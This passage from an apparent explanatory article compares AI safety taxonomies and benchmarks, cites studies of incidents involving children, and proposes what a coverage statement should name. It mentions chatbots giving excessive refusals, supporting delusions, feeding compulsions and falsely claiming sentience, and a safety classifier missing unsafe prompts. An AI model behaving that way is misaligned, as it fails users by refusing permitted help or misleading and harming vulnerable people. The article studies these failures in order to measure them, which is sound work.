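The simulated users could express suicidal thoughts but could never ask for explicit methods of self-harm, violence or crime, so the audit can't show whether a chatbot would provide them. The five vulnerabilities also don't include eating disorders or drug addiction, so a chatbot could do well in all 30 scenarios and still give dangerous diet advice.

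| | AILuminate | *DelusionEval* | *Nature Medicine* audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origin of the categories | Working group | Coded chat logs | Clinical problems |
| What the chatbot receives | One prompt | A real conversation up to a given message | Messages from a simulated user |
| Example of what it can find | Instructions for a crime | Support for a delusion late in a chat | Reassurance that feeds a compulsion |
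| Example of what it leaves out | Harm that builds up over a conversation | The user's response to the new reply | Requests for methods of self-harm |

The three evaluations would complement one another well, but they all score what a chatbot writes, so none could record what happened to Jacob Irwin's job.

### What 1,331 incidents involving children add

In *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked at harms that tests of a model's replies might miss. They collected 1,331 reported incidents involving children, 86% of them from the OECD monitor. Two researchers coded each incident for one harm to an individual, one wider harm to society and one main failure.

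| Where the main failure arose | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Deployment, governance and design for human use | 779 | 59% |
| Misuse | 297 | 22% |
| Model behaviour or technical fault | 196 | 15% |
| Handling of private data | 59 | 4% |

Two cases show why a better model might not be enough. In Almendralejo, Spain, pupils used an app to make fake nude images of girls at their school. The girls had never used the app, so no safeguard aimed at its users' wellbeing could have protected them. At a school near Baltimore, an AI system mistook a bag of chips for a gun, and armed police handcuffed a student. The error was fairly ordinary, but nobody had to check the system's result before the police responded.

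However, model tests could catch some incidents outside the 15%. For example, AILuminate tests whether a chatbot refuses to help with child sexual exploitation, and this study would usually count incidents involving such help as misuse. The researchers blame deployment for Snapchat's chatbot discussing unsuitable topics with accounts registered to 13-year-olds, but a tester could find that problem by posing as a 13-year-old.

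Despite its title, the study can't show how often systems that pass benchmarks go on to cause harm, because Jiao and colleagues' data don't include who made each system or how it scored on benchmarks. They also describe their findings on failures as provisional, because the coders agreed only moderately (Krippendorff's alpha 0.67). The coders had particular trouble separating violations of social norms from violations of rules, and improper use from malicious use. Both pairs fall within a single row of the table, so the broad totals may be more reliable than the finer ones.

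An empty category in the codebook may mean that the harm is rare, that nobody reported it, or that coders put its cases in a neighbouring category. Fourteen types of individual harm had no incidents, including "anxiety / distress" and "impersonation". Coders could choose only one type of individual harm per case, and the codebook has a separate type called "emotional distress", with 36 incidents. Many fake images of classmates could count as impersonation, but the coders filed such cases under sexualization.

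In a smaller study, *Child Safety in Generative AI*, Kong (2026) started with expert guidelines and checked them against 90 incidents involving children. Most incidents fitted the experts' categories. Kong also used 13 education incidents to generate 65 unsafe prompts. Three versions of Llama Guard, a model that screens prompts for safety, missed about half of these prompts.

More than half of those prompts were about cheating, such as requests for answers before an exam. AILuminate's 12 hazards don't include cheating, and many people would not call it a safety problem. Llama Guard was trained on its own safety taxonomy, so its low score may partly reflect a difference in what counts as unsafe.

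### One shared taxonomy or several

A single shared taxonomy would make coverage claims comparable. In the invented example, a developer has an incentive to publish the 90% figure, while a more careful competitor might publish the 45%. If both had to use the same list at the same level, buyers and regulators could see who had tested more and ask why a particular category was empty. *AILuminate* lists an international standard for hazards among its aims, on the grounds that industry, researchers and regulators need a common language.

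The drawback of a shared list is that everyone would miss the same harms. In the collection Prandi and colleagues analysed, one benchmark, BBQ, supplied 96.4% of the questions about discrimination. It is a good benchmark, but it concentrates on nine characteristics, such as race and gender, and takes a mostly Western view of them. A developer who relied on it could easily miss a bias that affects people only when two characteristics combine. Developers would also be tempted to train their models for the categories on the list and neglect other harms.

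Several taxonomies would miss different harms. Researchers found chatbots' false claims of sentience in chat logs, clinicians added harmful reassurance as a category, and users complained about refusals that a safety tester might have approved. But using several taxonomies makes results harder to compare and easier to report selectively.

A developer can get most of both benefits by using a shared taxonomy to report results and a different one to look for gaps. The second taxonomy should be built from a different kind of source. The MIT list would be a poor check on tests based on Weidinger and colleagues' taxonomy, because it was developed from that taxonomy. A list built from user reports would be more likely to include harms the tests miss.

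### What an honest coverage statement names

Readers tend to understand a score better than its limits. Of the 21 people Emmerson and colleagues asked to explore their dashboard, 20 said they understood what the scores meant, but only 10 said they understood what the scores did not represent. The limits should therefore appear next to the percentage, not in an appendix.

A useful statement would name:

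- the taxonomy, so that readers can look up the definitions
- its version, because adding or merging categories changes the percentage
- the level of detail, such as broad categories or subcategories
- the source of the categories, such as experts, incidents, chat logs or user reports
- the categories without a test, and the minimum number of tests that counts as coverage
- known harms that have no place in the taxonomy

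For the invented test set, the statement might read like this:

> We tested 18 of the 40 subcategories (45%) in version 3 of the Example Taxonomy, which a panel of experts drew up from published research. Each has at least 50 prompts, all single questions in English. We have no tests for the other 22, which we list below with our reasons. We also compared our prompts with 12 categories from user reports and found that they cover 5. The 7 they don't cover include excessive refusals and grief for a discontinued companion, neither of which appears in the Example Taxonomy. We did not measure what happens to users after a conversation ends.
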